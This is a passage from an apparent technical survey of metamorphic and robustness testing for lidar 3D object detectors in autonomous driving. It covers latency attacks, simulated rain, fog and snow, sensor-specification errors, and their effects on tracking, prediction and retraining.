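| Change | PointPillars: mean time | PointPillars: share of scans dropped | CenterPoint: mean time | CenterPoint: share of scans dropped |
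|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added points | up to +6.2 ms | up to +3.75 points | up to +3.9 ms | up to +2 points |
| Added obstacles | −0.4 ms | +0.25 points | +11.5 ms | +9 points, to 16.25% |
| Moved obstacles | not given | −4.25 points | not given | −3.5 points |

Pham and colleagues ran each test five times and checked the differences statistically. Added obstacles had a medium effect on CenterPoint. The added points had at most a small effect on either detector, and the difference was not significant for the 0.1-metre strip. Moving obstacles by 0.5 metres also slowed CenterPoint by a small but statistically significant amount, which is hard to reconcile with the fall in dropped scans.

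They attribute the delays to the removal of duplicate boxes, which compares candidate boxes with one another, so doubling the number of candidates can roughly quadruple the comparisons. Points beside a car can produce extra candidates even if the final output has the same number of cars. An earlier attack, *SlowLiDAR* (2023), slowed six lidar detection pipelines with specially calculated changes. According to Pham and colleagues, it alters 3,000 points at each of many steps, whereas ADPerf makes fewer than 670 changes in a single step and needs no access to the detector's internals.

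The explanation fits CenterPoint better than PointPillars, which was no slower with the copied obstacles. Pham and colleagues found that PointPillars produced fewer extra boxes, though each increase slowed it more. They timed each detector as a whole, so some of the delay could come from processing the added points before the detector produces any boxes. Timing the stages separately would show whether it does.

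The copied cars are not fully realistic. Pham and colleagues describe no step that removes the points behind them, and a car moved from 3 to 6 metres away should keep only about a quarter of its points. This lack of realism matters less when testing speed than when testing accuracy. Streets with many cars are common, and a detector that slows down as the number of cars rises will do so whether or not the points behind them are removed.

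An extra 11.5 milliseconds matters only if the detector is already near its deadline, which depends on the computer. These measurements come from one machine with an Nvidia RTX 3090 graphics card. With a faster card, the detector could still meet its deadline despite the delay, but a slower computer in a car could drop many more scans.

### A simulated car that stopped

Pham and colleagues also examined the effects of lost scans by passing the adjusted detections to Trajectron++, a program that predicts where other road users will go. With PointPillars, added points changed the predicted positions by up to 0.24 metres on average over the predicted path and 0.34 metres at its end. The changes were small partly because the detectors never lost more than two scans in a row and only 18.5% of the cars in the scenes were moving.

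In a test of Autoware in the AWSIM simulator, the car originally drove 60 metres and changed lanes among eight other vehicles, reaching its destination in 30 seconds. After the testers added four vehicles in the adjacent lane, the car stopped and never changed lanes, even when it was safe to do so. The share of scans that took more than 100 milliseconds to process rose from 13.8% to 23%, although detection accuracy stayed about the same.

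Pham and colleagues trace the stop to object tracking. Autoware treats an object as gone if it goes undetected for more than a second. When the object reappears, the prediction software has no history for it and predicts its path badly. The car then has to keep replanning, which takes so much computing time that the car freezes.

This account requires an object to go undetected in about ten scans in a row, at ten scans a second. If Autoware dropped 23% of scans independently, the probability of losing ten in a row would be about one in 2.4 million. The losses must have come in long bursts, or something else must have interrupted the detections. The four extra vehicles also changed the traffic, which could have affected the planning software directly. Slowing the detector without adding any vehicles would show whether delay alone can make the car stop.

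## Simulated rain, snow and fog in lidar scans

Simulated bad weather changes nearly every point in a lidar scan, whereas inserting a car changes only one part. The weather leaves the objects where they are, so a tester who simulates light rain can start with an invariance relation, which expects the same detections as before. In thick fog, however, the lidar may receive nothing from a car 40 metres away, and a detector that stops reporting that car has made no mistake. The relation therefore holds only up to some severity, which the tester has to work out.

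### How weather changes a scan

A lidar pulse weakens on its way to an object and again on its way back, because water droplets absorb some of the light and scatter some of it out of the beam. Kilic, Hegde and colleagues (2021), in *Lidar Light Scattering Augmentation (LISA)*, calculate the power that returns to the sensor, in arbitrary units, as

P = ρ · e^(−2αR) / R²

Here ρ is the object's reflectivity, R is its distance, and α is the extinction coefficient, which measures how much light the air removes per metre. The factor of 2 is there because the light travels to the object and back. Their simulator, LISA, treats a return as too weak to register if P is below 0.9/Rmax², where Rmax is the lidar's maximum range. For KITTI's lidar, they set Rmax to 120 metres.

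Suppose a car has a reflectivity of 0.4 and fog limits visibility to 100 metres. Meteorologists commonly define visibility as the distance over which a beam loses 95% of its light, which makes α about 0.03 per metre. The table gives the car's return as a multiple of the detection threshold.

| Distance to the car | Clear air | Fog |
|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 16 | 4.8 |
| 40 m | 4 | 0.36 |
| 80 m | 1 | 0.008 |

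The lidar registers this car up to 80 metres away in clear air but only up to about 31 metres in the fog. For a dark car with a reflectivity of 0.1, the limits are 40 and 21 metres.

Rain absorbs and scatters much less light than fog. According to a formula that Kilic and colleagues use to check their model, rain falling at 30 millimetres an hour has an extinction coefficient of about 0.003 per metre, a tenth of the fog's. It would weaken the return from the car at 40 metres by only about 21%.

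Raindrops cause errors mainly by producing false echoes. A drop 2 millimetres wide reflects only about 2% of the light that hits it, but 2 metres from the sensor the beam is still so narrow that the drop fills about a ninth of it. In LISA's model, this drop returns about twice as much power as the car at 40 metres in clear air. At 5 metres, the same drop's echo would be below the threshold, so false echoes cluster near the sensor.

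LISA places drops at random along each beam and compares the strongest echo from a drop with the object's. There are three possible outcomes:

- If neither reaches the threshold, the point disappears.
- If the drop's echo is stronger than the object's, the point moves to the drop.
- Otherwise the point stays, with a lower intensity and a noisier distance.

According to *Evaluating the Robustness of LiDAR-based 3D Obstacles Detection and Its Impacts*, the added distance noise is on top of the few centimetres of error that lidars normally have. LISA simulates snow the same way as rain. For fog, whose droplets are tiny and numerous, it uses a simpler version of the method that weakens returns and adds distance noise but creates no false echoes.

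### LiRTest and CooTest

*LiRTest* (2022), presented at the software testing conference ISSTA, applies metamorphic testing to lidar detectors. It alters recorded scans with simulated weather, which should leave the detections unchanged (invariance), and with geometric transformations, which should change the detections correspondingly (equivariance).

An Guo, LiRTest's lead author, later extended the approach to detectors that combine lidar data from several vehicles. *CooTest* (Guo, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) requires the detections to stay consistent whatever the simulated weather. It uses a criterion based on AP instead of strict equality, so the test still relies on ground truth, as TigAug's traffic-light test does.

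Six detectors were tested on V2V4Real, a set of real recordings from pairs of connected cars, to measure how well each detector found other cars.

| Simulated weather | Range of severity | Fall in AP |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0.1 to 10 mm per hour | 20.6% |
| Snow | 0.1 to 2.4 mm per hour | 21.7% |
| Fog | visibility of 200 to 1,000 m | 22.3% |

The three drops in score are nearly equal, although fog at a visibility of 200 metres weakens light about ten times as much per metre as the heaviest simulated rain. Attenuation alone is therefore unlikely to explain all three, and false echoes may account for much of the drop in rain. The scores also don't show whether the scans still contained any points on the cars that the detectors no longer detected.

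Some of those cars may have been impossible to detect. Guo and colleagues count cars up to 100 metres away, but with the lidar and car from the example above, fog with a visibility of 200 metres cuts the range from 80 to 42 metres, and fog with a visibility of 1,000 metres cuts it to 66. A second vehicle may be close enough to detect a distant car, but if neither lidar receives a return from that car, reporting the missed detection as an error is a false alarm.

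### Allowing for objects that disappear

Measurements in real fog suggest that the threshold calculation is too optimistic. In *Fog-FWL*, Ikeda, Oishi and colleagues (2026) parked vehicles 10 to 20 metres from a lidar and blew machine-made fog between them. Their experimental lidar recorded the complete returning signal, whereas an ordinary one keeps only the strongest peaks, usually no more than two or three. They classed the fog as moderate if the vehicles' returns kept 40% to 70% of their clear-air strength, and as hard if the returns kept less.

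In moderate fog, the object's return was the strongest peak for 26.4% of the rays passing through the vehicles' boxes. It was among the three strongest for 65.8% of these rays in moderate fog and 34.9% in hard fog. Yet at 40% of its clear-air strength, a return from the example car at 15 metres would still be about 11 times LISA's threshold. The vehicles' returns were often strong enough to register, but the fog in front of the vehicles produced stronger ones. LISA's fog simulation leaves out this effect because it creates no false echoes. The percentages depend on Ikeda and colleagues' sensor and on the patchy fog they made.

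A tester can loosen the relation to allow for lost objects, but a loose relation misses faults. *DeepTest* (2017), an early tool for testing steering models, describes this trade-off between missed faults and the many false alarms that a tight relation produces.

One remedy is to apply the relation only to nearby objects. The formula gives a suitable distance limit for each fog density. The tester should calculate it for dark cars, because they disappear first, which makes the limit in the example 21 metres rather than 31. The limit should be shorter still if the simulator includes echoes from the fog.

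Another option is to state a maximum severity, as Guo and colleagues do. This makes results easier to interpret, but no single limit suits every distance, and a cautious limit excludes the conditions that most need testing. The real fog in the DENSE dataset (also known as Seeing Through Fog) has a visibility of 20 to 100 metres, according to *Diffusion-Based Restoration for Multi-Modal 3D Object Detection in Adverse Weather* (2025). All of it is thicker than the thickest fog in CooTest. *Detecting the Anomalies in LiDAR Pointcloud* (2023) proposes a label-free score for how scattered and faint a scan's points are. A tester could use it to reject simulated scans that score worse than any real scan from the same lidar.

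Counting points deals with the problem more directly. For each box in the source output, the tester counts how many of the object's original points remain in the follow-up scan. LISA makes this easy because it labels every point as lost, moved or kept. The relation then requires the detector to find every object that keeps at least N points. To choose N, the tester can check how many points the detector needs to find nearly every car in clear weather.

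This version is a form of containment, so it needs a separate check for ghost objects. It also doesn't account for where the surviving points lie, even though thirty points spread over a car's side show its shape better than thirty on its bumper.

Testers can also choose comparisons that rule out poor visibility as the cause of an error. If a detector finds a car in thick fog, it should normally find it in thinner fog too, provided the simulator adds no new false echoes. Guo and colleagues look for real cars that a vehicle detects from its own lidar data but loses once it adds data from other vehicles. Both outputs come from the same altered scene, so the fog cannot explain the difference. In the 10% of tests they selected for the largest disagreement of this kind, the detector that merges finished detections made 1,202 such errors, compared with 454 in a random 10%. These counts also include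 tests with simulated communication faults.

### Simulated rain and real rain

Kilic and colleagues compared LISA with two earlier models on the Waymo Open Dataset, which contains recordings from Waymo's cars. One, by Goodin and colleagues, simulates rain. The other, by Bijelic and colleagues, simulates fog, and Kilic and colleagues adapted it to rain. The scores are mean average precision for vehicles.

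| Detector | Clear | Real rain | LISA | Adapted fog model | Goodin model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SECOND | 58.4 | 40.0 | 28.9 | 50.8 | 10.6 |
| Part-A² | 64.1 | 48.5 | 31.8 | 58.8 | 11.9 |
| PV-RCNN | 63.9 | 42.2 | 35.4 | 57.4 | 11.7 |

Goodin's model lowers the scores far more than real rain did. LISA also lowers them too much, and the adapted fog model lowers them too little. LISA is closer to the real result for PV-RCNN, but the fog model is closer for Part-A² and slightly closer for SECOND. The table therefore doesn't establish that LISA is the most accurate of the three, a claim Kilic and colleagues base on physical arguments.

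The comparison is rough because the rainy recordings show different streets and traffic. Including harder objects lowers SECOND's score from 58.4 to 51.5 in the clear scenes but only from 40.0 to 39.4 in the rainy ones, which suggests that the rainy scenes had few such labelled objects. The simulated rain may also have been heavier than the real rain. Kilic and colleagues drew its intensity from a distribution that appears to average 20 millimetres an hour, which is heavy rain. They acknowledge that a rigorous comparison would need clear and rainy scans of the same objects in the same positions.

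A simulator can be useful for training even if it exaggerates the weather. Retraining on LISA's scans raised the three detectors' scores in real rain by 2.3 to 5.7 points. But PV-RCNN gained more from retraining on Goodin's rain, which is far too severe, than on LISA's (4.5 points against 2.8). So better scores after retraining are weak evidence that a simulator is realistic enough for testing.

Driving on real roads also produces effects that these models omit. *Detecting the Anomalies in LiDAR Pointcloud* draws on more than 10,000 miles of recordings from trucks. In rain, the trucks' scans contained scattered points near the sensor, as LISA predicts, but also spray behind moving vehicles. In one heavy-rain scan, the echoes formed a sizable cluster that detection software could mistake for an obstacle. LISA is unlikely to produce such a cluster because it places drops independently of one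 another.

Fog varies from place to place too. Hahner and colleagues' 2021 fog simulator, which edits clear scans, assumes the same fog along every ray. Ikeda and colleagues argue that such models can't reproduce a bank of fog that hides only part of a car. Their simulator models drifting fog and the repeated scattering of light within it, and they used it to make 12,000 training scans.

### Real snow and easier detections

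Detection can even improve in heavier snow, contrary to what simulators predict. Yang and Bos (2026), in *Beyond the Snowflakes*, tested five detectors on two sets of real winter recordings, WADS-3D from Michigan and the Canadian dataset CADC. They sorted the scans by number of snowflake points and found that AP for cars tended to rise as the snowfall got heavier.

Falling snow still reduced detection accuracy somewhat. When Yang and Bos filtered the snowflakes out of the WADS-3D scans, AP improved by an average of 6.72%, although filtering made almost no difference on CADC. But cars in the snowier scans also had more lidar points on them, which outweighed this effect. The correlation between snowfall and points per car was 0.82 on WADS-3D and 0.73 on CADC.

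Yang and Bos suggest that snow on a car makes it slightly larger and covers shiny paint, which can deflect a pulse away from the sensor, with a white surface that scatters light in all directions. They cite a controlled study of clean and snow-covered vehicles that found both effects. But the comparison between light and heavy snow involves different cars on different streets, so it doesn't show that snowfall makes any particular car easier to detect.

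Simulators such as Hahner and colleagues' 2022 snowfall model add snow to the air but not to the cars. Their results show that detection worsens steadily as snowfall increases. A metamorphic test with such a simulator can usefully check whether a detector can handle airborne snow, but its violation rate poorly predicts performance in winter.

The study also supports counting points. Yang and Bos built a statistical model to predict which cars the detectors would find. On WADS-3D, the number of points and the distance accounted for about 40% to 50% of the model's predictive weight, while snowfall intensity accounted for less than 3%.

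### Corruption benchmarks and newer work

Corruption benchmarks damage a labelled dataset in many ways and measure how far each detector's score falls. KITTI-C, from *Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Object Detection to Common Corruptions* (2023), has 27 kinds of corruption for lidar and cameras, including rain, fog and strong sunlight. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) built a similar benchmark for lidar alone, using physical models to simulate rain, snow and sensor noise at several severities.

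Such benchmarks face the same difficulty as the invariance relation. Unless somebody removes the invisible cars from the labels, a detector loses points for missing them. Kilic and colleagues' own tests on KITTI show how large the falls can be. For moderately difficult cars, AP dropped as follows:

| Detector | Clear | Moderate fog | Strong fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars | 74.8 | 28.7 | 23.2 |
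| PV-RCNN | 79.4 | 43.0 | 31.2 |
| Deformable PV-RCNN | 83.0 | 43.6 | 35.5 |

The detectors in the first two rows can be compared because both were tested on scans with the same kind of damage. In moderate fog, PointPillars lost 62% of its score and PV-RCNN lost 46%. It is unclear how much of either loss was avoidable, because the scores combine cars with plenty of points and cars with none.

Many recent studies still test detectors from this period, including Yang and Bos's 2026 study, whose five detectors date from 2018 to 2021. Papers on newer methods report progress but no solution. *Open-Weather Robust 3D Detection via Dual-Critic Diffusion Alignment* (2026) concludes that robustness often remains limited once weather has severely corrupted the lidar data, and turns to radar, which bad weather affects less.

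To make simulated weather more realistic, Anand, Lohani and colleagues (2026) combine physical rules with a learned network in *Simulating Realistic LiDAR Data Under Adverse Weather for Autonomous Vehicles*, and compare the results with real snow and rain. Detectors trained on their simulated scans performed about as well as detectors trained on real ones. *WILD SAM* (2026) found that using both real and simulated bad-weather scans consistently beat using simulated scans alone for two detectors, PV-RCNN++ and Voxel-RCNN. These results are compatible because a simulator can come close to real data on average and still omit effects such as spray.

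New datasets also make paired tests easier. *FogDrive* (2026) contains 132,996 simulated frames, with a clear reference and three fog densities set by visibility. A tester can use the clear version as the source input and the foggy ones as follow-ups. For Fog-FWL's 7,527 real frames, Ikeda and colleagues took reference measurements before switching on the fog machine, so a tester can measure how much of each vehicle's return remains in the fog.

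### Searching for failures in tracking and prediction

Weather can also cause errors in the software that uses the detections. In *How Do We Fail?*, Delecki, Itkina and colleagues (2022) looked for rain that would make a system lose track of a vehicle or badly mispredict its path. Their system combined the PointPillars detector, the AB3DMOT tracker and CoverNet, which predicts where vehicles will go. They used LISA to add rain to 123 clear-weather, 20-second scenes from nuScenes.

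LISA's output depends on random draws, so the same rainfall rate can produce many different scans. Delecki and colleagues looked for sequences of scans that ended in a failure, using Monte Carlo tree search, which tries sequences of choices and concentrates on the promising ones. Each choice set the randomness for the next scan. The search also favoured sequences that were likely under the rain model, which directed it towards small, plausible disturbances rather than extreme ones.

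They counted a tracking failure when the estimated position was more than 2 metres off or the track was lost, and a prediction failure when the five most confident predicted paths all ended more than 15 metres from the vehicle's true position. They ignored failures that also occurred without rain. This comparison with the clear scene resembles a metamorphic test, although the failure criteria use ground truth.

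| Rain rate and type of failure | Scenes with a failure, guided search | Scenes with a failure, random search |
|---|---|---|
| 20 to 40 mm per hour, tracking or prediction | 51.2% | 25.1% |
| 5 to 15 mm per hour, tracking or prediction | 31.7% | 22.1% |
| 5 to 15 mm per hour, prediction only | 29.3% | 21.9% |

These are the shares of scenes in which a search of up to 2,000 iterations found at least one failure. They don't mean that the system would fail in half of all drives through heavy rain. The guided search took 90 minutes per scene, compared with 60 for the random search, so part of the guided search's advantage may come from the extra computing time.

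Delecki and colleagues looked for both tracking and prediction failures but found only tracking failures, because the system has to track a vehicle before it can predict its path. In some of these cases, rain may have removed too many points for any detector to find the vehicle, so a point count would be useful here too.

The prediction failures are harder to excuse. In one scene, the test car was waiting at a traffic light when the vehicle to its left started driving straight. With simulated rain, the vehicle's detected boxes seemed to turn right, and CoverNet predicted that it would cut in front of the test car. The system still detected the vehicle, but the error could have made the test car brake unnecessarily.

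In a simpler experiment without rain, Delecki and colleagues used the search to remove points from a single turning vehicle. Removing only 15 points from one scan changed the vehicle's detected heading by almost 180 degrees, and CoverNet then predicted that it would drive the opposite way. Weather tests, like rotation tests, should therefore also compare headings.

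## Lidar errors within the manufacturer's stated accuracy

A lidar makes small errors even in clear weather, and its manufacturer publishes their size. In *On the Robustness Evaluation of 3D Obstacle Detection Against Specifications*, Pham, Yang and Yang (2025) present SORBET, which adds errors of about this size to recorded scans. The changed scan should be one that a normally working sensor could have recorded of the same street, so the detector should report the same obstacles in nearly the same places. This is an invariance relation with a tolerance, although Pham et al. call it robustness testing.

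### Four changes to a scan

| Error | What SORBET does | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Range | Moves each point p to p + δ, where δ is at most 2 cm long | Whole scan, or labelled obstacles only |
| Missing point | Removes 1 point in 10,000 | Whole scan, or labelled obstacles only |
| Reflectivity | Removes 60% of the points, or adds 67% | Labelled obstacles |
| Range, growing with distance | Moves points by up to 2.5 cm within 30 m of the sensor, 4 cm from 30 to 60 m, and 8 cm beyond | Labelled obstacles |

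SORBET draws the 2-centimetre errors from a uniform, Gaussian or Laplacian distribution. One variant moves all of an obstacle's points in the same direction to imitate a badly calibrated sensor. The reflectivity percentages come from an earlier experiment on how a surface's colour affects the number of lidar points. Losing 60% of the points roughly corresponds to repainting a white car black, and gaining 67% to repainting a blue car white.

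Pham and colleagues confusingly call the removal of points "false positive". The data sheet they drew on, Ouster's *OS2 Long-Range High-Resolution Imaging Lidar* (2020), gives a false positive rate of 1 in 10,000. A false positive would normally be a point reported where there is nothing, so removing a real point imitates a false negative. To imitate false positives at the stated rate, a tester would add 10 to 12 stray points to a scan of 100,000 to 120,000, which is close to the number added in Zhou and Sun's smallest test of Apollo.

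### How well the changes match the data sheets

The data sheet lists the limits of 2.5, 4 and 8 centimetres as one standard deviation, measured on a dark surface. If the errors follow a normal distribution, about a third of real readings have errors larger than these limits.

The 2-centimetre limit comes from a stated accuracy, which may not describe the error in individual readings. Ouster's *OS0 rev7 datasheet*, for a related sensor, defines accuracy as the error in the mean of 100 readings of a fixed target. An error that remains after averaging shifts a whole surface together, whereas SORBET's main test scatters the points independently.

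SORBET also moves points in any direction, but a lidar measures distance along its beam, so a range error moves a point towards or away from the sensor. Goyal, Gutierrez-Barragan and colleagues (2025), in *Robust 3D Object Detection using Probabilistic Point Clouds from Single-Photon LiDARs*, make the same point about noise in difficult conditions. Sideways errors come from the beam's angle, which the OS2 data sheet lists as accurate to within 0.01 degrees, or 0.9 centimetres at 50 metres.

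The recorded scans already contain the sensor's errors, so adding independent errors of the same size makes the total scatter about 1.4 times as large as in a normal scan.

The reflectivity change is the least realistic because SORBET removes 60% of the points at every distance. In Kilic and colleagues' formula, a car with a reflectivity of 0.1 returns four times the power needed for detection at 20 metres, but too little beyond 40 metres. A black car should therefore keep most of its points when it is near and lose nearly all of them when it is far away. Pham and colleagues also don't describe reducing the intensity of the points that remain.

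The range test is still useful, because a detector that stops detecting a car when the car's points move 2 centimetres has a weakness, whichever way they moved. But the results don't show how often a working sensor would trigger that weakness.

### Results for five detectors

Pham and colleagues applied 15 variants of these changes to 3,769 KITTI scans. They tested PointPillars (2019), PointRCNN (2019), Voxel R-CNN (2020), the rotation-equivariant TED (2023), and the segmentation network in Apollo 5.5.

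They used the labels to compare the outputs. A car counts as detected if its box overlaps the labelled box with an IoU of at least 0.7. For pedestrians and cyclists, the threshold is 0.5. The first two columns of results show how many detections changed, as a percentage of those on the original scans. The last two show how many boxes moved by more than 10 centimetres in any direction, counting every box with an IoU of at least 0.25. The ranges cover the three noise distributions.

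| Detector | Detections changed: range errors in whole scan | Detections changed: 60% of points removed | Boxes moved: range errors in whole scan | Boxes moved: 60% of points removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars | 6.0–9.6% | 20.8% | 2.3–4.5% | 32.1% |
| PointRCNN | 13.7–17.5% | 23.5% | 14.1–19.1% | 28.1% |
| Voxel R-CNN | 4.9–6.4% | 15.0% | 4.7–7.4% | 26.8% |
| TED | 0–3.1% | 9.8% | 0–1.7% | 10.4% |
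| Apollo 5.5 | 6.4–6.8% | 20.1% | 15.5–16.0% | 28.4% |

TED was the most stable. Pham and colleagues credit its use of additional depth information, but the study's 2024 preprint, *Evaluating the Robustness of LiDAR-based 3D Obstacles Detection*, gives another reason: TED and Voxel R-CNN detect only cars, which are larger than pedestrians and so less affected by small errors. PointRCNN, which works on individual points instead of grouping them into voxels, was the most sensitive to range errors.

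A detection can change from correct to missed while the detector still reports the obstacle. Suppose a detector's box for a car 1.8 metres wide lies 30 centimetres too far to one side. Its IoU with the label is 1.5/2.1, or 0.71, so the car counts as detected. If the box moves another 3 centimetres, the IoU falls to 0.69 and the car counts as missed, although the box has barely moved. Such cases may be common, because the median IoU on these scans was only about 0.7 to 0.8. An ordinary metamorphic test would avoid this problem by matching the boxes from the two scans directly, and the comparison would need no labels.

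The count of changed detections also seems to include gains, where the detector finds an object only in the altered scan. Adding points to the obstacles changed between 1.8% and 13.2% of detections, yet Pham and colleagues report slightly better results overall. A gain after adding points isn't a fault, but a gain after adding range errors means that the detector missed the car on an ordinary scan, since both scans are about equally plausible.

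Range errors keep every point in the scan, but removing 60% of the points can leave too few on an object to detect it. A distant pedestrian with ten points, for example, would be left with four. PointRCNN's 23.5% figure therefore includes both detector faults and missed objects that no detector could have found. Counting the points left on each object, as suggested for fog, would help separate the two.

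Pham and colleagues also report that detectors typically amplify a 2-centimetre error five to eight times. But according to the preprint, these figures are medians for only the minority of boxes that moved by more than 10 centimetres. That cutoff is already five times the error, so the medians don't show how far a typical box moved.

### Why one missing point can matter

A tiny change can remove an obstacle whose score is close to a threshold. According to its documentation, Apollo applies its confidence threshold of 0.1 to the average score of all the grid cells in a cluster. Suppose four cells score 0.13, 0.12, 0.10 and 0.06, an average of 0.1025. Losing one point changes the height and point count of its cell, and if that lowers the cell's score from 0.12 to 0.10, the average falls to 0.0975 and the obstacle disappears. A cluster with exactly three points, Apollo's minimum, is even more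 fragile because losing any one of them puts it below the minimum.

Apollo fits the smallest box it can around the outline of a cluster of points. Losing a single outermost point can therefore also shift an edge of the box or rotate the whole box.

The preprint reports results for removing points from labelled obstacles, at most two points per scan. PointPillars, Voxel R-CNN and TED had no changed detections and no large shifts. PointRCNN had 17 changed detections, or 0.1%. Apollo had 245, or 2.5%, and 1,510 of its boxes moved by more than 10 centimetres.

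The missing points probably don't fully explain Apollo's second figure. Two points from each of 3,769 scans make at most 7,538 removed points, so on average at least one in five would have had to move a box by more than 10 centimetres.

### Detectors that disagree with themselves

In the preprint, PointPillars gave the same results in all five runs on identical scans, while the number of obstacles PointRCNN detected varied by four to seven. Range errors in the whole scan changed far more detections, between 1,786 and 2,285, so PointRCNN's main result still holds.

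This variation often comes from rounding. A graphics card adds many numbers in parallel, in an order that can differ between runs, and each addition rounds its result. With three significant digits, adding 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right gives 100, because rounding removes each 0.4, but adding the two small numbers first gives 101. *Detectable by Design* (2026) measured the effect in a network that finds distinctive points on 3D shapes. Two runs differed by less than 0.0003, but the difference occasionally changed which points survived non-maximum suppression.

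Pham and colleagues also ran Apollo five times but don't report how much its results varied. In one test, they added uniform range errors to the labelled obstacles only, and none of the 38,268 detections by PointPillars, Voxel R-CNN and TED changed. Gaussian errors with the same 2-centimetre limit changed between 255 and 533 detections in each detector. The uniform errors may therefore never have reached the scans, or may have been far smaller than intended. Yet in the uniform-error test, 3.9% of Apollo's detections changed and 13.0% of its boxes moved by more than 10 centimetres, so these changes may partly reflect variation between runs.

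If those scans were effectively unchanged, Apollo's figures came from variation between its runs, or from some other difference in how the testers processed the original and changed scans. More than half of the 6.5% of detections that changed under range errors in the whole scan would then be unrelated to sensor noise. The 20.1% that changed under reduced reflectivity is too large to explain this way. This possibility also adds to the doubt about Zhou and Sun's ten-point result, because they tested an earlier Apollo segmentation network without rerunning the unchanged scans.

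Counting how often repeated runs on the original scans break the relation would provide a control. *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications* (2024) uses a similar measure for general computations, the percentage of output values that differ between two runs. Only violations in excess of the control can be attributed to the sensor errors.

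### From shifted boxes to predicted paths

Errors in a car's detected positions can cause errors in its predicted path. To measure this, Pham and colleagues took position errors from Apollo's detections of obstacles within 10 metres and fed them into two prediction programs. Trajectron++ ran on 150 scenes from nuScenes, and Apollo's own predictor ran in a simulator where one other car drove in a parallel lane for ten seconds. They applied the errors to either every frame or every third frame, and repeated each simulation 20 times.

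The predicted paths in Apollo shifted by less than 0.3 metres on average. The table gives three examples from the largest 1% of shifts. Each result lists the average sideways shift along the path, then the shift at its end.

| Position error: sideways, along the road | Frames affected | Trajectron++ | Apollo |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 cm, −9 cm | Every third | 0.10 m, 0.14 m | 0.52 m, 0.77 m |
| −6 cm, +2 cm | Every one | 0.06 m, 0.06 m | 0.79 m, 1.14 m |
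| −5.90 m, −3.16 m | Every one | 5.91 m, 5.93 m | 0.01 m, 0.00 m |

The shifts in the first row account for the study's claim that small errors increase the deviation of predicted paths "by up to 17.3×" on average and 25.6 times at the end. These ratios match the sideways shifts of 0.52 and 0.77 metres divided by the 3-centimetre sideways error. They are not increases over Apollo's normal prediction error, and they leave out the 9-centimetre error along the road. The sideways shifts are 5.5 and 8.1 times the full position error of 9.5 centimetres. Pham and colleagues attribute the two ratios to errors in every frame, but the numbers match the test with errors in every third frame.

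An error in only some frames can do more harm than the same error in every frame, because it makes a car seem to swerve. If a car appears to move 6 centimetres sideways between frames a tenth of a second apart, its apparent sideways speed is 0.6 metres a second. A predictor that extrapolated from that speed would place the car 60 centimetres to one side a second later. If every past position is off by the same 6 centimetres, the apparent speed doesn't change and the predicted path should shift by only 6 centimetres. Trajectron++ behaves this way in the second row.

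A constant position error of 6 centimetres moves the end of Apollo's predicted path by 1.14 metres. That is enough to take a car in the middle of its lane across the lane line, which is 0.935 metres from the car's side. Yet a constant error of almost 6 metres moves the path by only a centimetre. Pham and colleagues mention large fluctuations in Apollo's predictions and filtered the runs to reduce them, but they don't report how much two sets of runs differ when no error is added. It is therefore unclear how much of Apollo's result the position errors caused.

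The worst Trajectron++ results have explanations other than small lidar errors. In one test, Pham and colleagues replaced a single past position with the one before it, and the predicted path moved by up to 9.77 metres. This replacement makes a moving car appear to stop for a frame and then jump forward, a far larger disturbance than a few centimetres of lidar noise. In another test, the predicted path ended on the pavement after a position error of 5.90 metres. That error is puzzling, because they report a largest shift of 2.3 metres for any detected obstacle.

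The errors also reached the predictor unsmoothed, because the testers inserted them after Apollo's tracker, which smooths detected positions. The errors came from separate KITTI scans, so nobody knows whether they would recur in every frame of a real sequence, every third frame or only once.

In some of the extreme cases, Apollo's simulated car made brief, unnecessary stops. These delayed the car but did not change its planned path. Finding out whether such errors would cause unsafe driving requires tests in which the car reacts to its own detections throughout.

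### What retraining gained and cost

Pham and colleagues retrained PointPillars, PointRCNN and Voxel R-CNN on training sets of the original size, with a third of the scans unchanged and two-thirds altered.

| Altered scans used | Obstacles found in altered scans | Changed detections |
|---|---|---|
| Range errors | +0.3% to +1.2% | −0.8% to −10.6% |
| 60% of points removed | +6.5% to +10.8% | −8.5% to −11.5% |

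The last column must show relative changes, because Voxel R-CNN's 10.6% reduction is larger than its original rate of 6.4%. Its rate would fall only to about 5.7%.

Retraining on range errors made almost no difference on unaltered scans, but retraining on thinned obstacles made the detectors find 4.4% to 5.1% fewer obstacles in those scans. Pham and colleagues suggest that the detectors saw too few obstacles with their normal number of points, because the altered scans had replaced original ones. Adding the altered scans to the full original set might avoid the loss, but training would take longer.

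The smallest gains may be due to chance. *EviScope* (2026) reports that seven training runs of the same 3D detector, differing only in random seed, produced scores spanning 1.51 points on a 100-point scale. The measures aren't directly comparable, but a 0.3% improvement after one retraining is weak evidence of a real gain.

A newer method orders the training scans by comparing detector outputs, without using labels. Han, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Provisioning Robust and Efficient LiDAR Perception for Autonomous Driving*, run seven detectors on each scan before and after corrupting it with rain, snow, noise or a change in point density. They match the boxes, then add the mean change in confidence, the mean of 1 − IoU, and half the share of unmatched boxes. For example, if one of two boxes is matched with an IoU of 0.8 and its confidence drops from 0.9 to 0.7, while the other box disappears,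 the total is 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.25 = 0.65.

The new detector then trains on the scans in order from least to most sensitive. Together with changes that make the detectors smaller and faster, this raised AP on corrupted scans by an average of 4.03 points for PointRCNN and SECOND. That figure doesn't separate the benefit of the order from the benefit of training on corrupted scans. The sum of three numbers could also serve as a graded metamorphic test, with testers checking the scans with the highest totals first.

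### Newer detectors

Nobody appears to have run SORBET on detectors newer than TED. The closest evidence comes from *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, which compares the newer PillarNeSt and FocalFormer3D with PointPillars and CenterPoint under deliberate attacks. One attack uses knowledge of the detector to choose small shifts in the existing points. On nuScenes, this attack lowered AP for cars by 10.0% for PointPillars, 20.2% for PillarNeSt, 38.9% for FocalFormer3D and 65.5% for CenterPoint. The most and least affected detectors are both older, so these results give no reason to expect newer detectors to be more robust.

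We can infer little from these losses about the effect of ordinary range errors, because sensor noise isn't chosen to exploit a detector's weak points. An attack without access to the detector's internals typically caused a loss of less than 2.6%. Even that attack searched for harmful changes, while SORBET draws its errors at random.

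## Inserting the same car into camera and lidar data

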